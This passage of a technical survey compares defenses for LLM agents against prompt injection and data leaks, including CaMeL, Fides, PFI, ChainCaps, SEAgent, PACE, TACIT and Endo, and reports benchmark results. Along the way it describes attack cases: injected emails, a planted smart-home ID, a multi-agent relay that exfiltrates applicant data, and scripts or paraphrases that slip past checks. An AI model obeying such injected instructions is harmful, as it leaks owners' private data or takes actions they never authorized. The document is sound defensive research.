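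A malicious email can still cause a wrong answer or a wrong date, but the planning model receives only a yes or no from it, which is too little to contain an instruction to send money.

With its policies enabled, Fides stopped every AgentDojo attack that would have violated them. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, which makes the result less surprising. A phone maker would have to choose the labels without seeing the attacks first.

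Averaged over the four environments, the simple agent completed about 84 percent of ordinary tasks without checks and 42 percent with them. Fides completed 50 percent with checks. Its lead over the simple agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity rule forbids.

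Fides tracks data that the agent copies, but it doesn't prevent all inference. If an agent messages the housemate only when an email mentions a hospital, the housemate can learn something about the email from receiving the message, whatever the message says. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against such implicit flows but judged it too restrictive, because after reading anything private the agent could make almost no calls that anyone else might notice.

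### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before the agent reads any outside data. For the noodle request, the program might be:

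`emails = searchEmails("Lisa noodle recipe")`

`items = quarantined_model("List the ingredients", emails)`

`addItemsToShoppingList(items)`

The quarantined model reads the emails but cannot call tools, so a stranger's email can influence the items but cannot add a fourth line that sends a message. The program may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs, but the privileged model has to write every branch in advance.

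CaMeL tags each value as the program runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a check before the program starts, one tag lists who may read the value and the other records its sources. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, though they are not unforgeable references. To track them, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter for a restricted form of Python. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the model cannot define its own functions in this restricted form.

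A fixed program does not guarantee correct arguments. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using her ID from a recent message. CaMeL wrote a correct program, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the program gave the attacker access. A policy on the sources of IDs could have stopped this, but only if the message the owner had told the agent to use counted as an untrusted source.

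Much therefore depends on the policy. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) applied CaMeL to the choice of software packages from npm, a public registry. A strict policy refused all 348 ordinary cases in the test because it treated all registry search results as untrusted. Two looser policies refused none of them but stopped no attacks either. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) identifies the same weakness in Fides, which, like CaMeL, checks where a value came from but not whether it is correct. The paper proposes accepting an untrusted value if enough independent sources confirm it. That could work for a company's phone number, but not for Lisa's recipe, which appears only in her email.

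Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further gap when several agents work together. Three agents each ran CaMeL. The first retrieved information about job applicants from a database, the second summarized it, and the third sent the summary to a colleague named Julie. The database also contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The second agent never showed this instruction to its privileged model, but included it in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

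The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions. It was tested on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The strongest models resisted nearly all attacks without either defense. Only 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5's result may not hold against attackers who adapt to it.

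On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the program had to be complete before the agent saw any data, such as the dentist's email about a moved appointment.

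Multi-CaMeL also inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter. A value can keep a trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it, especially if the program skips a branch that would have changed the value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of such agents, revealed the flaw.

### Asking the owner about untrusted data

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system that also gives its trusted model a label such as `#DATA0` in place of untrusted text. A separate agent with few rights processes the text. But where CaMeL and Fides apply a policy, PFI alerts the owner whenever untrusted data would enter a privileged call, enter the final answer or become an instruction for the trusted model. The alert shows the text, its source and its destination. For the noodle request, the owner would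 see "rice noodles", from Lisa's email, on its way to the shopping list.

This handles both of the report's emails correctly if the owner reads the alerts. Across four models, attacks affected 39 to 81 percent of AgentDojo tasks with an unprotected agent, and none with PFI. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever PFI raised an alert, because the owner could then refuse. That result holds only if owners never approve an attack by mistake. PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task, against 4.11 for an agent that asks before every call. It also took 63 percent longer and nearly doubled the text the models had to process.

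Owners can reduce the alerts by choosing to always trust a source. Always trusting the mail search removes the alert for the noodles, but it also removes the alert for the doctor's sentence.

### A budget for every value

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches to each piece of data a list of the effects it may still be used for. The system is a proxy that passes messages between an agent and its MCP servers and can block calls. It requires no changes to the agent or the servers.

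ChainCaps describes each effect by an operation and a scope. The operation might be sending data to a web address, writing a file or running a command, and the scope limits it to certain addresses, folders or commands. A value's budget B is the set of effects the value may still have. A budget that allows one scope also allows every narrower scope within it, so data that may go to any page on a website may also go to one particular page.

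Budgets start at the source. Each source o has an initial budget Init(o), and everything read from that source receives it. The rest comes from manifests, which declare what each tool does with data. A tool's manifest lists the effects the tool can have, and contains a set Pass(t), the widest budget that anything produced by tool t may have. If the tool takes the values x₁ to xₖ and produces y, then

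B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

The sign ∩ means that only effects in all of these sets remain. A value can therefore lose possible uses as it passes through a chain but cannot gain any, which is attenuation applied to data.

Before a call a to tool t has an effect, ChainCaps works out the exact effect it requires, Req(t, a), and finds the set D(a) of all values that contributed to its arguments. It allows the call only if the effect is in the budget of every one of them:

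Req(t, a) ∈ B(x) for every x in D(a)

The proxy cannot trace which words in the conversation led the model to write an argument, so it also keeps a context budget, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. This budget applies to whatever the model writes next.

On the example phone, suppose that text can have three effects: appearing on the owner's screen, going onto the owner's private list, and going onto the shared list. Lisa's email has all three in its budget. The doctor's email has only the first two. If a summarizing tool with no limits of its own combined the emails, the summary could appear on the screen or the private list, but not on the shared list. The model's conversation changes in the same way:

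| What happens | Context budget afterward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for the noodles | Screen, private list, shared list | |
| The agent reads Lisa's email | Screen, private list, shared list | |
| It adds "rice noodles" to the shared list | Screen, private list, shared list | Allowed |
| It reads the doctor's email | Screen, private list | |
| It tries to add the doctor's sentence to the shared list | Screen, private list | Blocked |
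| It tries to add "soy sauce", also from Lisa's recipe, to the shared list | Screen, private list | Blocked |

ChainCaps allows the noodles and blocks the doctor's sentence. No rule about the two functions could do both. ChainCaps also blocks the soy sauce, because the proxy can't detect that the doctor's email didn't influence it.

The example also assumes that the two emails have different initial budgets. If the manifest gives one budget to everything that `searchEmails` returns, ChainCaps treats both emails alike and either blocks the noodles or allows the leak. Someone would have to write a rule that distinguishes the two, for instance by sender.

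### Why a longer chain cannot widen a budget

Jiang and colleagues prove what they call non-amplification. Let O(a) be all the sources that contributed, directly or through other values, to the arguments of a call. If ChainCaps allows the call without a special exception, then

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every o in O(a)

In words, every source behind the call had permission for this effect from the start. The proof follows the data through the chain:

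1. A value fresh from a source has that source's initial budget, so it has no effect in its budget that the source lacked.
2. A tool's output has only those effects that are in the budgets of all its inputs. If no input has gained an effect that its sources lacked, the output hasn't either. Repeating this argument covers a chain of any length.
3. Text that passes through the model receives the context budget, which is also an intersection, so it gains nothing there.
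4. The final check requires the effect to be in the budget of every contributing value. By the first three steps, the effect was therefore in the initial budget of every source.

If the initial budgets are correct and the manifests are accurate, the doctor's email cannot reach the shared list through the proxy, no matter how many calls the agent makes or in what order. Nobody has to foresee the chain of calls, and approving functions one by one gives no such guarantee. The proxy cannot limit data that moves outside it.

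### How well budgets worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, of which 56 were attacks and 26 were ordinary work such as writing reports or updating files. They ran each task three times per model, with and without the proxy.

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
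| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

All five models completed every ordinary task without the proxy, so it reduced task completion very little on this set, and it added only 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. The researchers chose attacks that combine tools, so the first column is not an estimate of how often agents leak data in ordinary use. Newer models have since overtaken all five and might resist more of the attacks by themselves, but the proof does not depend on the model.

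Removing the intersection rule weakened ChainCaps more than removing any other part tested. In a set of recorded runs, the share of attacks blocked fell by 17 percentage points without the rule and by 7 points without the context budget.

The paper also compares ChainCaps with Fides and PFI on recorded runs. Jiang and colleagues modeled Fides as a single secrecy label on each value and PFI as isolation between functions, rather than running either system. ChainCaps blocked between 24 and 63 percent of the attack runs, depending on the language model, while their versions of Fides and PFI blocked 8 to 24 percent and 3 to 14 percent.

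They defend budgets by arguing that single labels cannot easily express which of several outlets a value may reach. Ten independent outlets have 1,024 possible combinations, each needing its own label, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. This is a fair objection to labels such as "secret" and "public", but a weaker one to Fides, whose labels can be sets of permitted readers and also combine by intersection. The comparison therefore supports using sets but provides little evidence about which complete system is safer.

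### One private email can close most outlets

The blocked soy sauce is an example of the main practical drawback. Once the model has read the doctor's email, nothing it writes can go to the shared list for the rest of the session, even if the owner's next request has nothing to do with health. Reading several kinds of private data makes this worse, because the context budget keeps only the outlets permitted for every kind.

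ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45 percent of a set of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the context budget at the start of each task lowered the figure to 20 percent. The reset is safe only if the conversation also starts afresh. Otherwise, the model could copy the doctor's sentence from an earlier task under the new, wider budget. A reset doesn't help if one task needs both emails, or if a single search returns both.

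Fides and CaMeL avoid part of the problem by keeping text in separate variables, so the text about soy sauce and the doctor's sentence can have different labels in the same session. But the planning model then has to work without seeing the text.

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, clears the conversation after every round, which consists of a user's request and everything the agents do in response. For the next request, a separate model picks out the earlier messages and tool results that seem relevant. SEAgent puts these back into the conversation and restores their connections in a graph of which tools and agents passed information to which others. The restrictions from the doctor's email therefore apply to the new request only if the model picks that email.

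SEAgent then checks the graph for paths that its policies forbid. One policy blocks any path from an unverified outside source to a tool that makes a change of moderate or high sensitivity. No attack in AgentDojo or in an extended version of InjecAgent succeeded against SEAgent. On ordinary tasks in another benchmark, its false alarm rate was zero for tasks that used one or two tools and about 5 percent for those that used three or more.

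With the selective memory, the agent's share of correct tool calls fell from 74 to 50 percent in tasks with two tools but rose from 67 to 78 percent in tasks with three or more. Overall, the share fell from 73 to 68 percent.

SEAgent, however, labels whole tools. If it labels the mail search an unverified outside source and adding to the list a moderately sensitive change, it blocks the agent from adding the noodles. If adding to the list is labeled low sensitivity, the policy allows both the noodles and the doctor's sentence.

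### Exceptions, and what the owner asked for

Some restricted data should be allowed through. The doctor's email may recommend ibuprofen, and the owner may want it on the shared list so the housemate can buy it. ChainCaps allows such exceptions with a signed token that works once, for a specific effect and for data with a specific history. A misled agent cannot forge the token or use it for another call. But the owner, or someone acting for the owner, still has to decide whether to issue it, and the software cannot check whether that decision is wise.

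PFI's alerts and SEAgent's prompts leave the same decision to the owner. SEAgent also has an option to "always allow this pattern". Its paths run from tool to tool, so a permanent exception for the ibuprofen could also cover other text from the mailbox.

Fides can allow an exception for small answers, such as a yes or no about a meeting. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but thirty can distinguish more than a billion possibilities. A policy that accepts such answers from private data must therefore limit how many the agent may pass on.

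A system can settle some of these cases by checking the owner's original request, without asking the owner again. PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) makes two checks immediately before each call. The first looks for a path from protected or untrusted data to a harmful effect. The second compares the effect with what the owner's request authorized, including the target, the arguments and any budget. Text from tools or documents cannot add to that authority.

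Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately and together on a subset of tasks with a Qwen model. In AgentDojo, the agent without a defense completed 77 percent of ordinary tasks, and 37 percent of attacks succeeded. The agent completed 14 percent of ordinary tasks with only the check on data paths, 65 percent with only the check against the owner's request, and 67 percent with both. No attacks succeeded with any of these three versions. The data-path check alone thus blocked most useful work, while checking against the request identified most of the calls that were safe to allow.

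In the full tests, on eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of all the defenses in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. In a smaller test, an attacker who could revise the attack after each failure succeeded on 21 of 30 targets against the unprotected agent and on none against PACE. Even with PACE, 31 percent of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in one version of InjecAgent.

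The version Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that the path check blocked if the check against the request approves it. This makes the agent much more useful, but the proof that no forbidden path remains applies only to a stricter version, which they did not test. To recognize protected data in an argument, PACE compares text and looks for certain encodings, so it can miss a paraphrase or a secret split over several calls. For example, an agent might get the doctor's sentence past this comparison by rewording it.

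Their study also tested CaMeL and found much worse results than Peters-Gill and colleagues did. In the most successful group of AgentDojo attacks, 28 percent worked against CaMeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The two studies used different models, attacks and set-ups, so neither figure should count as CaMeL's general rate.

### Someone has to write the manifests

The largest differences in the ChainCaps tests came from the quality of the manifests. Manifests written by experts blocked every attack in a separate test and allowed every ordinary task. Manifests written with a checklist did nearly as well, blocking 90.9 percent of attacks. Naive manifests were both too lax and too strict. With them, ChainCaps blocked only 27.3 percent of attacks and completed only half of the ordinary tasks.

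A program that comes with ChainCaps can find some common mistakes, such as a scope that covers every address or a source without an initial budget. It cannot detect a tool's hidden behavior. If a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps searches its name and description for words that suggest an outside effect, and blocks the tool if necessary. This search found every sink in the researchers' collection but also flagged many harmless tools.

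The shopping list app shows why a manifest is hard to write in advance. Its developer knows that the app can share lists, but whether a housemate can currently see this one depends on the owner's settings. If the manifest describes a shared list as private, it will let the doctor's sentence through, and the proof of non-amplification will still hold because the call stays within the budget that the manifest wrongly grants. SEAgent also depends on correct labels. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people correct them, and both of SEAgent's false alarms came from a label that classed Wikipedia as unverified.

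### Effects the proxy cannot see, and harm without a leak

Most of the attacks that still worked against ChainCaps used scripts or a shell. An agent can write a program to a file and run it later, and the program can send private data over the network without making a call that goes through the proxy. A chain of shell commands can also pass data from one program to the next inside a single call. Jiang and colleagues suggest checks in the operating system or the network for these cases. A phone avoids both problems if its function list includes no way to run code.

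Budgets can also restrict which actions untrusted text can trigger. If a stranger's calendar invitation has no budget for opening windows, ChainCaps can block that call once the model has read the invitation, even though no private data is leaving. The drawback is again that the owner's request to open the windows would fail in the same session.

But budgets don't help when every instruction comes from the owner's account and no restricted data moves, as when the agent in the earlier example deleted the last copy of a patent application.

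## Letting the agent write programs in a capability-safe language

ChainCaps has trouble with agents that write and run programs, because a program can send data without making a call that the proxy sees. An opposite approach is to let the agent act only through programs, and to have a compiler check each program before any of it runs. The compiler rejects a program that uses a right it wasn't given, or that could carry private data to an outlet. It can check several steps together because the model writes them as one program instead of choosing one call at a time.

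*Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind named TACIT. A longer version, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, explains how it works. The agent has a tool that accepts code in Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language. TACIT compiles the code and runs it if the compiler finds no error. Otherwise it returns the error messages, and the model can try again. The code can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library. The agent's own software must support MCP but can be written in any language.

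### Types that list capabilities

In TACIT, a capability is a value in a program, such as an object that represents one file. Older object-capability languages also treat capabilities as values, but Scala records them in types too. A type normally describes the kind of value, such as text or a whole number. Here it also lists the capabilities the value may retain.

Suppose `f` is a file. A function that writes text to it has this type:

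`String ->{f} Unit`

The function takes text (`String`), returns no useful value (`Unit`) and may use `f`. The part in braces is the capture set. The compiler checks it against the function's code, so a program cannot use `f` without listing it there. If the set is empty, the type is `String -> Unit` and the function is pure, meaning it can compute something from its input but cannot write to a file, contact a server or print anything.

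TACIT uses pure functions to protect private data. Its library returns such data in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`. A program can work on the text only through `map`, which applies a function to the text and wraps the result. Because `map` accepts only pure functions, a program can shorten a private letter or count its words, but cannot send it to anyone.

Types also prevent a program from keeping a capability for too long. To use a folder, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with the folder's name and a block of code. The library gives the block a capability for that folder that is valid only while the block runs. If the block returns a function that would use the capability to read a file later, the compiler rejects the program. The function's type would have to list the folder's capability, and the type of the block's result cannot mention it.

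Some checks can only happen while the program runs. For example, a program may compute a file's path as it runs, and the library can only then check whether the path is inside the folder.

### The shopping list as a program

For the shopping list, suppose the phone's library offers these operations:

- `searchSharedMail(query)` returns text from emails that the housemate also received, as an ordinary `String`.
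- `searchPrivateMail(query)` returns text from all other emails, as `Classified[String]`.
- `ingredients(text)` is a pure function that picks out the ingredients.
- `sharedList.add(items)` adds items to the list that the housemate sees. `sharedList` is a capability.

If Lisa sent her recipe to both the owner and the housemate, the agent can submit this program:

`val recipe = searchSharedMail("Lisa noodle recipe")`

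`sharedList.add(ingredients(recipe))`

The compiler accepts it. `recipe` is ordinary text, `ingredients` turns text into a list of items, and the agent has the `sharedList` capability. Now suppose a misled agent tries to copy the doctor's email:

`val letter = searchPrivateMail("test results")`

`letter.map(text => sharedList.add(List(text)))`

The compiler rejects this program. The function passed to `map` takes the hidden text and adds it to the list, so its type is `String ->{sharedList} Unit`. But `map` requires a function with an empty capture set, `String -> Unit`. In TACIT's tests, the compiler rejected agents' programs for the same reason when they tried to print a secret key or write classified text to a file from inside `map`.

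Two shortcuts also fail. `sharedList.add(List(letter))` does not compile, because `add` takes text and `letter` is a wrapper. The program could convert the wrapper to text, but the result is always `Classified(****)`, so the housemate would see only that string and nothing private.

The wrapper also prevents a leak that Fides allows, in which the agent messages the housemate only when an email mentions a hospital. A test on wrapped text gives a wrapped answer, which the program cannot use to decide whether to send a message. The program can use the answer inside `map`, but it cannot send anything from there.

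The model never sees the doctor's email, so the agent can process it and still add soy sauce from Lisa's recipe afterward, which ChainCaps would block. But someone has to sort the emails into shared and private. If Lisa wrote only to the owner, her recipe is private under this rule, and the compiler rejects adding the noodles too. The library could then offer a function that shows the wrapped ingredients to the owner and adds them if the owner agrees. TACIT's design similarly includes an operation that reveals wrapped data but requires a capability the agent lacks.

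### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee requires three properties of the language in which the agent writes:

1. **Capability safety.** A program cannot forge a capability or hide that it needs one.
2. **Capability completeness.** Every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, unless the system can contain the effect while the program runs.
3. **Local purity.** A type can require that a particular piece of code use only certain capabilities, or none.

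Ordinary Scala lacks the first property. It allows unchecked type conversions and lets a program look up parts of itself by name while it runs. Either feature could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability, so TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids both. Safe mode also removes the usual print functions, which would let a program produce output without a capability.

An error message could contain a secret, but the language cannot forbid errors, because a program may divide by zero or run out of memory. TACIT catches these errors at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which the library can wrap.

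The system also relies on parts it cannot check: the compiler, the library, the software that runs the compiled code, and an optional local model that may read classified text. Without the local model, an agent could not summarize a private letter. TACIT treats the larger hosted model that writes the programs, and anything that model reads, as untrusted. The types should keep classified text away from the hosted model even if the company that runs it were hostile.

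Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but they have not yet proved that safe mode delivers capability safety and local purity. VirtusLab, a software company, also noted that safe mode was available only in the compiler's nightly test builds. An undiscovered error in the compiler could therefore let a bad program through.

### How well agents managed

To test security, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of secret keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 tasks with each of 10 injected instructions, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain secrets. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every injection but revealed secrets in response to 2 of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 3 of the 120 injection trials and in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests.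 With the wrapper, neither model revealed any secrets.

That result follows largely from the design, since the model never receives the secret text. The agents' performance on ordinary tasks is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99 percent of them with the wrapper and 83 percent without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90 percent with it and 88 percent without. The researchers suspect that Claude's 83 percent came from their set-up, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

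Two benchmarks also tested whether writing Scala made agents worse at general work. τ²-bench simulates customers of an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems.

| Model | Test | Tasks solved with ordinary tool calls | Tasks solved with checked programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, shop | 53.3% | 57.0% |
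| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, shop | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, shop | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The fall on SWE-bench Lite is five tasks out of 300. On τ²-bench, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of programs needed further attempts, usually one or two. But the functions in the τ²-bench version return customers' details as ordinary values, so the table shows the effect of writing Scala, not the effect of working with data hidden from the model.

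AgentDojo is a better guide to that second drawback, because in TACIT's version the functions that read mail and files return wrapped data. Across two models and 1,926 attack trials, only one attack counted as successful under the benchmark's criteria. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended another, as the attacker wanted. The researchers describe the agents as about as useful as those under CaMeL, but the figures vary widely. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of the office tasks and CaMeL 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64 percent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1 percent.

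### A chain over several requests

Suppose the owner asks in the morning for a summary of the doctor's email. The agent's program passes the wrapped email to the local model, receives a wrapped summary and prints it. TACIT has two output channels, so the owner's screen shows the summary while the hosted model receives only `Classified(****)`. In the afternoon, the owner asks for the noodles. Programs in that session can still use the summary, but it is still wrapped, so a program that tries to put it on the shared list does not compile. The agent can compute the summary's length, but the hosted model cannot see the length either.

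This protection lasts for any number of requests, as long as the text stays in the wrapper. It does not cover text that the model has read. If the library had returned the doctor's email as ordinary text in the morning, the model could type the sentence into a program in the afternoon. The compiler would accept it, because text between quotation marks carries no record of where the model learned it. The model also receives the summary as ordinary text if the owner quotes it in a later request.

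The guarantee also doesn't cover indirect signals. A program could run longer if the email mentions a hospital, and someone who measured the delay would learn one bit of information.

### A granted right used for a bad end

An agent with `sharedList` can fill the list with nonsense, and its program will still compile. The types limit which rights a program uses and where wrapped data goes, but they don't ensure that the action is what the owner wants. In TACIT's version of the AgentDojo bank, for instance, `sendMoney` takes the recipient as text, so the compiler does not check whose account it is.

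A program that deletes the last copy of a patent application would also compile if the agent had access to the folder. In the attack described earlier, each step came in its own request, so the compiler would check three separate programs and accept each one. Scoped access still reduces the damage, because the agent cannot delete anything outside the folder.

### A library function that does more than its type says

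The compiler can check the agent's code, but it cannot fully check the library, which sometimes needs features that safe mode forbids. For example, a function may cache earlier results to avoid recomputing them. This is harmless if code outside the function cannot detect it, but the compiler cannot verify that. The programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts its declared type. VirtusLab explains that the agent cannot use this mark in its own programs, because otherwise it could declare them safe itself.

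Suppose the developer of `ingredients` marks it this way and later adds code that sends every text to an advertising company. The function still has a pure type, so the agent can pass it the doctor's email inside `map` and the program will still compile. Using TACIT's local model requires the same kind of trust. The model is typed as having no side effects, but whoever runs it has to make sure that it does not keep the text and use it in later answers.

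The AgentDojo version of TACIT may have this weakness. The published signatures of `sendEmail` and `sendMoney` show no required capability, and the instructions warn the model that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. If the compiler treats these functions as pure, a program can email private text from inside `map`. Injections would still be much harder because the separate model that reads the text has no tools, but local purity would not keep the text private.

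Another gap is that the types can't control what an external program such as `git` does if the library lets an agent run it. The researchers recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach.

### Filling holes in a running program

*LACUNA*, from May 2026, comes from the same research group and takes the idea further. Instead of sending whole programs to a tool, a programmer leaves a gap in an ordinary Scala program, and the model fills it when the program reaches that point. One of its examples asks the model to subtract 50 from a balance and return the new amount:

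`agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`

`Int` means the answer must be a whole number. The compiler checks the model's code as if a programmer had typed it there, so the code can use only the variables and functions visible at that point. In the example, the model wrote one line that subtracted 50 and a second that returned a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejected both lines together, so the balance stayed at 100.

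Checking a whole program before it runs matters for requests that change several things. Suppose the dentist moves an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday. An agent that makes one call at a time may delete the old entry and then fail to create the new one because it supplied a badly formed time. If the agent submits both steps as one program and the compiler can detect the mistake, the old entry stays because the program never runs. A program that compiles can still stop halfway if the calendar app fails.

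LACUNA also makes classified data more useful. In TACIT, the hosted model has to write the function for `map` without seeing the text it will process. LACUNA lets a trusted local model read the text and then write more code inside that function. The compiler checks the new code too and still requires it to be pure.

Task completion fell much more with LACUNA than in TACIT's tests. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 90 percent with ordinary tool calls and 76 percent with LACUNA. The paper calls this "on par", but 14 percentage points is too large a difference for that description. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 33 to 29 percent. In one group of tasks, the compiler rejected 89 percent of that model's programs, so the agent made hardly any progress. The researchers ran each task once and switched off the models' reasoning, which may explain part of the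 difference from TACIT. The drop would probably be smaller with stronger models that write better code.

In AgentDojo, 7 of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. LACUNA does not stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a right that the task needs.

### Endo Familiar: the same rights without the types

Endo is a set of tools for running untrusted JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. It relies on Hardened JavaScript, an extension of the language. Its `lockdown` function makes built-in objects safe for programs to share, its `harden` function prevents changes to other objects, and its compartments run code with only the objects and modules that their creator supplies. These additions let JavaScript follow the object-capability model. The companies Agoric and MetaMask already use Hardened JavaScript to isolate third-party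 code.

Endo Familiar demonstrates these tools with an AI agent. According to *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* (2026), an essay in support of the project, the agent starts with only the right to read one document of instructions and receives further rights as the task requires them, such as permission to write to one file. It works inside a compartment to count the letters in a piece of text. Later it summarizes a folder on another computer without any indication that the files are remote, because it uses a reference to the folder in the same way as a local one.

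The essay argues that this design would have stopped the attackers who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, because the assistant would have had no right to add an email address. That is convincing if the assistant's job never includes adding one. But people who have lost access to their old email may need the assistant to add a new address, and then it needs both the right to do so and a reliable way to verify who is asking.

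JavaScript has no capture sets, so Endo enforces its limits while the program runs. A program that tries to use something it was never given may fail after its earlier steps have taken effect. Endo can keep private text away from the shared list by processing the text in a compartment that has no reference to the list. But a compartment usually returns a result, and the code outside has to treat that result as private too, whereas TACIT's wrapper keeps the result private automatically. Endo's advantage is that far more developers know JavaScript well than know Scala's experimental features, and models are probably better at writing JavaScript too.

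### What app developers would have to supply

With a library like TACIT's, developers must declare which results are private and which capability each effect requires, in a form the compiler can check. An annotated function list leaves out both facts. The mail app's developer would mark search results as `Classified`, and the shopping list app's developer would make `add` require `sharedList`.

Neither developer has to know about the other app. The type of `map` covers every outlet that requires a capability, including one in an app the owner installs later, whereas Spera's closure needs a rule for every way functions can combine. The compiler's check also covers every branch and every possible email, so nobody has to test the 3.2 million chains. But if the shopping list's developer forgets to require a capability, a program that leaks the doctor's email will compile.

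The library needs a moderate amount of code. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, the part that all apps could share has about 1,000 lines, and the airline and the shop each needed a few hundred more, about as many as the tool descriptions they replaced. Agents can help write these parts, and people can review them before an agent uses them. Glama's *TACIT* describes a ready-made coding agent built on the system, which denies access by default and can grant it temporarily or for one session.

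The rule for `map` excludes all outlets, so the agent could not copy the doctor's advice even to the owner's private list. For files, TACIT solves this with a special function that accepts wrapped text and writes it only to protected folders. The shopping list's developer would need a similar function for private lists, one that stops accepting wrapped text as soon as the owner shares the list. Deciding what to classify is harder than writing the code. VirtusLab warns that classifying too much makes an agent much less useful, because much of its value comes from reading emails and documents.
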